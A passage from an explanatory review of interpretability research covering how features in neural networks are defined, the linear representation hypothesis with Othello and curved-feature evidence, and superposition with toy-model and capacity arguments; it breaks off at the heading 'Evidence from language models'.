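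A functional definition comes closest to what mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the computation. A model might also represent one concept in several ways. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that finding a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests doesn't show that this is the model's only representation of refusal. Bereska and Gavves add the condition that a feature can't be broken down into simpler, independent factors, which assumes that the breaking down eventually stops.

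### Discovered or chosen

Many researchers write as though it does stop and there is one correct set of features to find. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that the network already has natural divisions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most developed argument for this position. It assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, that the features' directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be recoverable, and that the inputs thoroughly cover every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other dictionary of M features can describe all the vectors with at most K features each. It also proves that no dictionary of any size can describe them all with fewer than K features each, and that any dictionary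 with fewer than M features needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all the cases with fewer words overall.

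Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that real models satisfy its assumptions, so they tested the theory's prediction that SAEs of different sizes should find many of the same features. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

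These results are hard to explain if the choice of features is arbitrary. But two features counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows their directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. That is much closer than two random directions would be in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two features the same. Embedding models also don't write text, so the result may not carry over to models that do.

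The theory also leaves some freedom when one feature implies another. Suppose "jazz" has strength p and direction a, and "John Coltrane", which is only active when "jazz" is, has strength q and direction b. For any non-negative number λ:

pa + qb = (p + λq)a + q(b − λa)

Both sides give the same activation vector, and each of the two features is active on the same inputs on both sides. But the direction for "John Coltrane" is b on the left and b − λa on the right, so the data can determine when each feature is active without determining its direction.

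Williams and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the search for one true decomposition rests on an unexamined assumption. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explains the firing in terms of ion channels. In their view, a set of features is good if it helps people understand, predict and change a model, and the best set for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Some choices are still better than others, since a random direction would usually be useless for all these purposes.

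Leask, Bussmann and colleagues provide some experimental support in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They found that small SAEs are incomplete because they miss features that larger ones contain. But when they trained another SAE on the directions of a large one, many of the large SAE's latents broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so the large SAE wasn't made of indivisible units. They advise researchers to look for such units by other methods or to choose whichever SAE size suits the task.

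Peng and colleagues do the reverse, using a large dictionary to break down small ones. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary has a separate latent for each. They conclude that small SAEs combine features that larger ones separate. But they treated the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features, and Leask and colleagues found that latents in large dictionaries can also be compounds. Writing one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic. SAEs' failure to find a unique set of features also doesn't show that no such set exists, since the method may be at fault.

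## Whether features are directions: the linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding features assume that each feature is a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase was rare before *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers use the hypothesis to justify a method without testing the hypothesis itself.

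Barez and colleagues write the hypothesis as a sum:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation vector for an input x, each φ is the fixed direction of one feature, and each α is that feature's strength on this input. Olah splits linearity into two conditions. The first is that features add, so the activation for an angry French sentence contains the vector for "angry" plus the vector for "French". The second is that intensity scales the vector, so a furious sentence has a longer "angry" vector that points the same way. If both conditions hold, the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction roughly measures that feature's strength, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation changes the strength.

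In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested how much is left out when features are simply added together. Claflin trained an SAE on activations from OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from weighted sums of its latents and from products of pairs of latents. The second network removed about 23 per cent of the error, but the products accounted for only 4.5 per cent of that improvement. Pairwise interactions therefore contributed little in this layer, though the test could have missed more complicated ones.

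Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, separates a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all of a model's features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak form is good but the strong form is speculative, and warns that finding many linear features does little to support the strong form. One proposed safety strategy is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. If the strong form is false, the list could be incomplete however long it gets.

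Some knowledge may have no corresponding feature. Smith argues that a chess-playing network could move its knights correctly using a collection of small heuristics, without representing the rule for knights anywhere.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things people mean when they call a concept linear. For the concept male–female, they are:

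1. All the word pairs share a subspace. The step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman".
2. A linear probe can measure the concept.
3. Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A concept can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the vectors for "king" and "man" are (0, 0) and (0, 5), and those for "queen" and "woman" are (1, 3) and (1, 1). A probe that reads only the first number separates the sexes perfectly. But the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 3) and from "man" to "woman" is (1, −4), so no single vector makes both changes. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that in image models, too, a probe's success doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for editing.

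Park and colleagues prove that the three meanings fit together at the very end of a language model. There, each word's logit is the dot product of the final vector, λ, with the word's stored vector, γ. The log of the odds between two words is the difference between their logits:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

If the differences for all male–female pairs point in one direction, that direction is a linear readout of the odds within each pair. To change the concept, we add a vector to λ. This vector must have a positive dot product with the male–female direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently, such as English–French. Adding it raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the odds of "roi" over "king".

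This vector is generally not the male–female direction, because the two belong to different spaces. Doubling the first number in every γ and halving the first number in every λ would not change any dot product between a γ and a λ, so the predictions would stay the same. But two word directions at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles because their dot product is 3. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine which set of angles is meaningful.

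Park and colleagues choose a geometry by requiring that independent concepts be at right angles. They call a replacement for the dot product that satisfies this requirement a causal inner product. Using Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary, they define it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The vector to add to λ is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the concept's direction. This formula assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing a random word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man. The assumption still allows many other inner products, and Park and colleagues picked a simple one.

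"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, representing each concept by a set of word pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the vectors of a pair's two words aligned better with the average difference of the other pairs than random differences did. Adding enough of the male–female vector to the model's activation after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

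Most independent concepts also came out nearly at right angles, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges it, and Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce the same pattern for concepts that aren't independent. The change from "king" to "queen" doesn't depend on how one interprets the angles.

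A larger limitation is that the proofs apply only to the last layer, because they use the final dot product. Park and colleagues say that they don't address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues note the same restriction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which offers a theory of why training produces linear structure. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of a model. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that Park and colleagues' method also needs two-valued concepts with pairs of single-token words.

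### Word analogies and Othello

Word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector, made the idea of linear features popular. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers test word vectors on such analogies by doing this arithmetic and checking whether the nearest word is the right answer. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on the usual analogies. Lee and colleagues report that it scored below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger test with more kinds of relation.

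Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from BATS, and nearly all of them passed because the researchers used a different model and an easier test. Their test only required the differences to line up better than random ones, whereas an analogy question requires the arithmetic to produce exactly the right word. A relation can have a shared direction and still vary too much from pair to pair to give exact answers.

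The board game Othello provides better evidence, because researchers know what the model ought to represent. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs flips them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves from lists of moves. The model's input never included the board, but a nonlinear probe could read the board's state from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

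In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
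| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square scores 61.8 per cent. A probe would get about 75 per cent if it recognised the empty squares, which on average make up roughly half the board over a whole game, and guessed the colour of the rest.

The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. Suppose the activations contain one linear feature for whose disc it is and another for whose turn it is. To detect black discs, a probe must respond to "mine, black's turn" and "yours, white's turn" but not to the other two combinations, and no weighted sum of the two features can do that. A nonlinear probe can compute colour from the two features itself, so its success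 showed that the activations contained the information, but not that the model stored colour nonlinearly.

Other experiments found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and found that linear probes work even on a model with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

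Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 unfinished games, they chose a disc and added the direction for its new owner to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved by a more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

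This is strong evidence that the model computes its moves partly from a linear representation of the board. Late in the game, though, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board first becomes readable. Changing the board representation still had the intended effect in late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one way to find legal moves.

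The Othello result means that a failed linear probe may only have had the wrong labels. But it also lets defenders of the hypothesis explain away any failure by relabelling the feature until it looks linear. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. The relabelling in Othello is easier to defend because there is evidence for it beyond the probes. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a model that tracks ownership.

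### Circles, helices and curves

Some features can't be redescribed as a single direction because one direction can't hold all the information the model needs. Engels and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Projecting the circle onto any single direction flattens it into a line, so days on opposite sides can end up in nearly the same place. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write that the circle mediates the model's computation and that no single direction can replace it.

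Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represented numbers as points on a helix when adding two-digit numbers. A point's height on the helix can show roughly how large the number is, and its angle can show something that repeats, such as the last digit.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a curved representation in much more detail, in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. It represents this count along a curve, but a linear probe can still predict the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A researcher who looked only at the probe's accuracy would wrongly conclude that the count is a direction.

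But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variation took six dimensions. The probe succeeds because the curve also advances along one direction, just as height tells you how far you have climbed a spiral staircase.

Two interventions showed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace to predict line breaks. Removing the subspace from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second intervention, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed the activation only within the six dimensions.

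The argument that a single dimension would have failed comes from how the model uses the count, not from either intervention. An attention head has to compare the number of characters so far with the line width, and it does this with a dot product. If each quantity were a distance along a single direction, the dot product would just multiply them. A count of 40 on a 50-character line and a count of 20 on a 100-character line would both give 2,000, although 10 characters remain in one case and 80 in the other.

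Now suppose the count and the line width are both points on a circle of radius one. The dot product of two such points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is greatest when they coincide. If the head first rotates one set of points slightly, the dot product peaks when the count is just below the line width, which is when the model should prepare to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the head's weights. Before the head's matrices act on them, the directions for counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger line width. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

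A curve can still satisfy Olah's two conditions. In the sum at the start of this section, we can replace a fixed direction φ with φ(θ), a vector that moves along a curve as the count θ changes. We can still scale this vector by a number α and add it to the vectors of other features. Gurnee and colleagues treat the character count this way and call it a multidimensional feature. They take the position on the curve as the model's estimate of the count and the length of the vector as the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues add that any reversible linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes, just as it maps lines to lines. Saying that the days of the week occupy a particular plane is therefore as much a linear claim as saying that French is a particular direction.

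The strong form of the hypothesis is false if it requires every feature to be a single direction, but it may be true if each feature can have a small subspace. This weaker claim needs a limit on the number of dimensions, since otherwise the entire activation space would count as one feature. It also leaves out how the days of the week are arranged within their plane, and that arrangement is what matters for calculating with them.

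The character count may not be a single curved feature. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and that together reproduce the curve closely. Each latent has a fixed direction, so the same representation can be described as one curve or as ten directions. The curve makes the comparison with line width much easier to understand, but the researchers could draw it only because they already knew to sort the activations by character count.

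Onion codes are harder to reconcile with linearity. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, represent token positions in concentric layers. A vector's length helps determine which position it refers to, so doubling the vector changes its meaning instead of its intensity. This violates Olah's scaling condition, and giving the feature more dimensions doesn't fix the problem. Such codes may be less useful in transformers, because layer normalisation rescales the vectors each block receives.

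### What would count against the hypothesis?

Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can test this claim unless the settings are named. Circles and onion codes are evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which is falsifiable. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features they meant.

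Lee and colleagues propose that every claim that a feature is linearly represented should name the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. The feature is linearly represented at that location if a linear readout can predict it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate, and requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

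The evidence supports naming all four. In Othello, switching from "black" to "mine" reversed the conclusion for the same model and layers. GloVe's score fell sharply on a different set of analogies. Steering also depends on the data. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built steering vectors for six models from 38 datasets of wanted and unwanted answers. Steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were far apart relative to their spread, with a correlation of 0.76. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and the correlation doesn't show that the separation causes better steering.

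However, the proposed definition is too broad. The character count, with an R² of 0.985, would qualify as linearly represented under any reasonable tolerance, and interventions on its subspace would show that the model uses it. The definition would therefore miss the curve, Gurnee and colleagues' main discovery. One fix would be to require that changing the activation along the readout's own direction is enough to change the behaviour. The tolerance also matters, since linear probes for black and white discs fail if the definition allows 5 per cent error but pass in some layers if it allows 26 per cent.

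Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a feature must also specify what kind of object the feature is. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a vector that controls whether a model refuses requests. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed its direction from activations, where only the line it lies on matters. Both experiments worked, and they presented them as evidence for one "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but say that they test different claims. A probe is a third kind of object. If we doubled the first number in every activation, a steering vector's first number would have to double to have the same effect, while a probe's would have to halve to give the same reading.

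However, a more precise finding about one feature in one layer of one model may not generalize to other features, and researchers will keep replacing the models they study. It would be more useful to know when features become linear. Lee and colleagues cite one attempt to find out by Merullo and colleagues, who studied relations between pairs of words in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations whose pairs often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, tended to have a linear form, while rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives, did not. Researchers can use this rule to predict whether untested relations are linear, and it would be evidence against the rule if many common ones were not.

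## How a network stores more features than it has dimensions: superposition

If features are directions, GPT-2 small's residual stream has room for only 768 of them at right angles to one another. A model that can write about history, cooking and football presumably needs more. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores the extra features along directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, which means a readout of one feature also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

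Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce this arrangement. Because they used very small networks and defined the features themselves, they could tell by inspecting the weights.

### The toy model

The input x is a list of m numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means that the features are sparse. The model compresses the list into a vector h with only d dimensions, where d is smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild the list:

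h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the model gives to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature's direction, and b adds a constant to each result before the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the model never benefits from superposition, so it keeps the d most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense. But as Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the model began to store extra ones. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important last.

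The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The model can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, or it can set W = (1, −1), which points the two features in opposite directions and is called an antipodal pair. With the antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly. If both are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0.

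Which option is better depends on how often the features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose both features are equally important. Ignoring one feature and always guessing its average gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair, with no bias, gives a loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active. The pair is therefore better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 0.16. As p falls, the two loss curves cross and the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it in trained networks as well as in the formulas.

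They also trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. The features had split into small groups, each arranged in one of these shapes and at right angles to the other groups, so that features in different groups didn't interfere. The researchers thought this was almost too elegant to be true and suspected that it was partly a quirk of the toy model.

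### Five features on a pentagon

When five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, shared two dimensions, the best trained solution arranged them as a regular pentagon. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume every feature is either off (0) or fully on (1).

Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so unit vectors along them have an overlap (a dot product) of 0.309. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.809. When only one feature is on, the negative overlaps are harmless because ReLU removes them. The positive ones need a negative bias to cancel them, and the vectors have to be slightly longer to make up for the bias. A squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447 do this exactly. If only feature 1 is on, the model's readings are:

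- Feature 1: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- Features 2 and 5: 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0
- Features 3 and 4: 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which ReLU turns into 0

Two dimensions can therefore recover any one of five features without error. The trouble starts when several are on at once:

| Features on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
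| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, each increases the other's output, which is a fairly mild error. Two non-neighbours cause a worse error, in which the model misses both and detects a feature that isn't present. For example, when features 1 and 3 are active, the output for each is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, which is negative and so becomes zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its output is 1.447 × 0.618 − 0.447 = 0.447.

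When features are rarely on, the pentagon is more accurate than giving two features a dimension each and guessing the average for the other three. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the pentagon's total squared error averages 0.03 per input, compared with 0.14 for the dedicated dimensions, and two or more features are on together in only 2.3 per cent of inputs. If each is on half the time, the pentagon's error is 1.51, compared with 0.75, and two or more are on together in 81 per cent of inputs. Superposition needs sparsity because it fails when features are on together, which sparsity makes rare.

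### Why high dimensions have so much room

Five directions in a plane must overlap a lot, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions can be nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard argument for this. A separate coin flip sets each entry of a d-dimensional vector to either 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the terms mostly cancel. The probability that the dot product exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2).

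A set of m random unit vectors in d dimensions has about m²/2 pairs. If m is below exp(dμ²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than μ is less than one, so at least one choice of m vectors has no such pair. Setting μ = 0.2 keeps all the directions at least 78 degrees apart. Only two lines in a plane can be that far apart, but the formula guarantees about 2,000 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096 dimensions.

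### Storing a feature and reading it back

Even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly, the interference from all the active features adds up. The number of features a model can use therefore depends on k, the number active at once, and on how later layers read them.

Garg and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength to within a small error ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation, but the two claims have different requirements.

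A feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". To keep interference low, each probe must be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions. The features themselves can be much closer together. Garg and colleagues construct a set of features that probes can still read although they all point in almost the same direction, but this requires long vectors. If every direction and probe has length close to one, the features must be nearly at right angles to each other.

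The table compares how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active.

| What the readout must do | Dimensions, up to a constant factor | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recover every combination, by any method | k log(m/k) is enough | Exact recovery, no noise |
| Recover every combination with linear probes | k² log m is enough; k² log(m/k) / log k is necessary | Strengths between −1 and 1; fixed error ε |
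| Recover a given combination with linear probes, with high probability | k log m is enough | Random directions, chosen independently of the active features and their strengths |

The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all the active features has the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k/ε. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and probes can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With too few dimensions, at least one probe overlaps by more than ε/k with 2k or more other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating k of the features with that sign shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

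Even so, for a fixed k, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe barely changes the bound. This is consistent with the ReLU being essential in the pentagon, because the pentagon fails on some pairs of features and the bound allows no failures. For two features in one dimension, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of the features' variance as they become rarer, while a linear decoder always misses at least half. Recovered variance is an average over inputs, so it can be nearly complete even if the decoder fails whenever both features are active.

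Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of active features instead of the worst possible set. If the directions are random, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, the chance that any reading is off by ε or more is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For 100,000 features with 20 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, while the construction that covers every combination needs about 74,000. Language models have widths in the thousands, so they could plausibly store this many features if occasional errors are acceptable. But a trained model's directions aren't random, and the features in a text aren't an arbitrary set. Vompa points out that "Christmas" and "December" often occur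 together and may have similar directions, which helps with ordinary texts but could cause problems with a phrase like "Christmas in July".

### Features that occur together

In most of the toy models, features switch on independently. When Elhage and colleagues made some features switch on together, the model tended to put these features at right angles if there was room. Otherwise, it placed them side by side or merged them into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, because interference between them never caused an error.

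Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used more realistic correlations, taken from real text. For each of many Wikipedia passages, they recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in it, then trained the same kind of ReLU model to compress and rebuild these lists. The words served as the known features.

In this model, interference is often useful. Suppose the word "Christmas" contributes only 0.6 to its own reading. The reading is still correct if "December" and other related words are usually present and contribute the remaining 0.4. For example, on real passages the model recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of each band member's surname, but almost none when given any of these words alone. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reading. When related words appeared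 without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU usually prevented a false detection.

Using correlations between features also takes smaller weights than filtering out interference. Filtering needs a vector of length about one for each of the m features, so the squared lengths add up to about m. If correlations let the model describe the data in d dimensions, the total can be as low as d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours using the correlations, and so does a very small d. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, and recovering another 4,073 required a nonlinear one.

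The months formed a circle in this model, as Engels and colleagues had found for the days of the week in language models. January appears more often in passages with February or December than in passages with August, and the circle reproduces this pattern. The model's task didn't require calculating with months, so a circle in a language model's activations is, on its own, weak evidence that the model uses the circle for arithmetic.

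Other shapes do reflect calculation. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which represent a number by position along a line. They trained a small network on 1,000 American cities to predict the direction from one city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations that could produce a map. The network still learned two directions that represent the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe could place cities it had not been trained on (R² of 0.98).

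Keeping only these two directions of the embedding lowered accuracy from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent, while removing only these two lowered it to 22.4 per cent. The network has two features, longitude and latitude, and doesn't need superposition to store them, even though a plot of the cities looks like 1,000 overlapping features in a plane. Similarly, the circle that appears when a network learns modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) comes from two features, the sine and cosine of an angle.

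### Computing with superposed features

A model must also compute with the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of every input feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With this method, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse, a network with 40 neurons and 100 features used some neurons for several features each and still computed useful approximations.

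In one solution the model learned, two features share a neuron unequally. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), with output weights of 1/2 for the first feature and 2 for the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly gives 1 for the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the activation is 0.5, which correctly gives 1 for the second output and adds only 0.25 to the first. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

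*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that approximately detects, for every pair among m features, whether both are active (the logical AND). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the layer needs about m^(2/3) neurons. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs. The paper also shows that a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 through many steps, using added layers to clean up the accumulated errors.

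Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give limits on how many features a set of neurons can compute. Their own constructions apply a threshold after each stage and reach a capacity that *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes as nearly quadratic in d. The limit comes from the number of weights, since a layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights of limited precision, which can't specify an exponential number of unrelated operations. A network can therefore store far more features than it can compute in any one layer.

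*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a stored vector must have for threshold units to compute the AND of each pair of features correctly. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and checks the sum against a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and the unit should fire only at 2. When few features are active, pairs with one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, so there are many more chances for false alarms than for misses. Moving the threshold from the midpoint of 1.5 closer to 2 therefore reduces the number of dimensions needed.

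| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| Probability that every output is correct goes to one | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

These figures assume random feature directions, randomly chosen active features and a k that grows much more slowly than m. Getting every output right is the easier requirement because errors come in clusters. One unusually bad reading of a feature can spoil many of the pairs that contain it, so a rare failure adds a lot to the average error. Li and colleagues count only the dimensions of the stored vector and give every pair its own output unit, so their result doesn't conflict with the limits on neurons.

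### Evidence from language models

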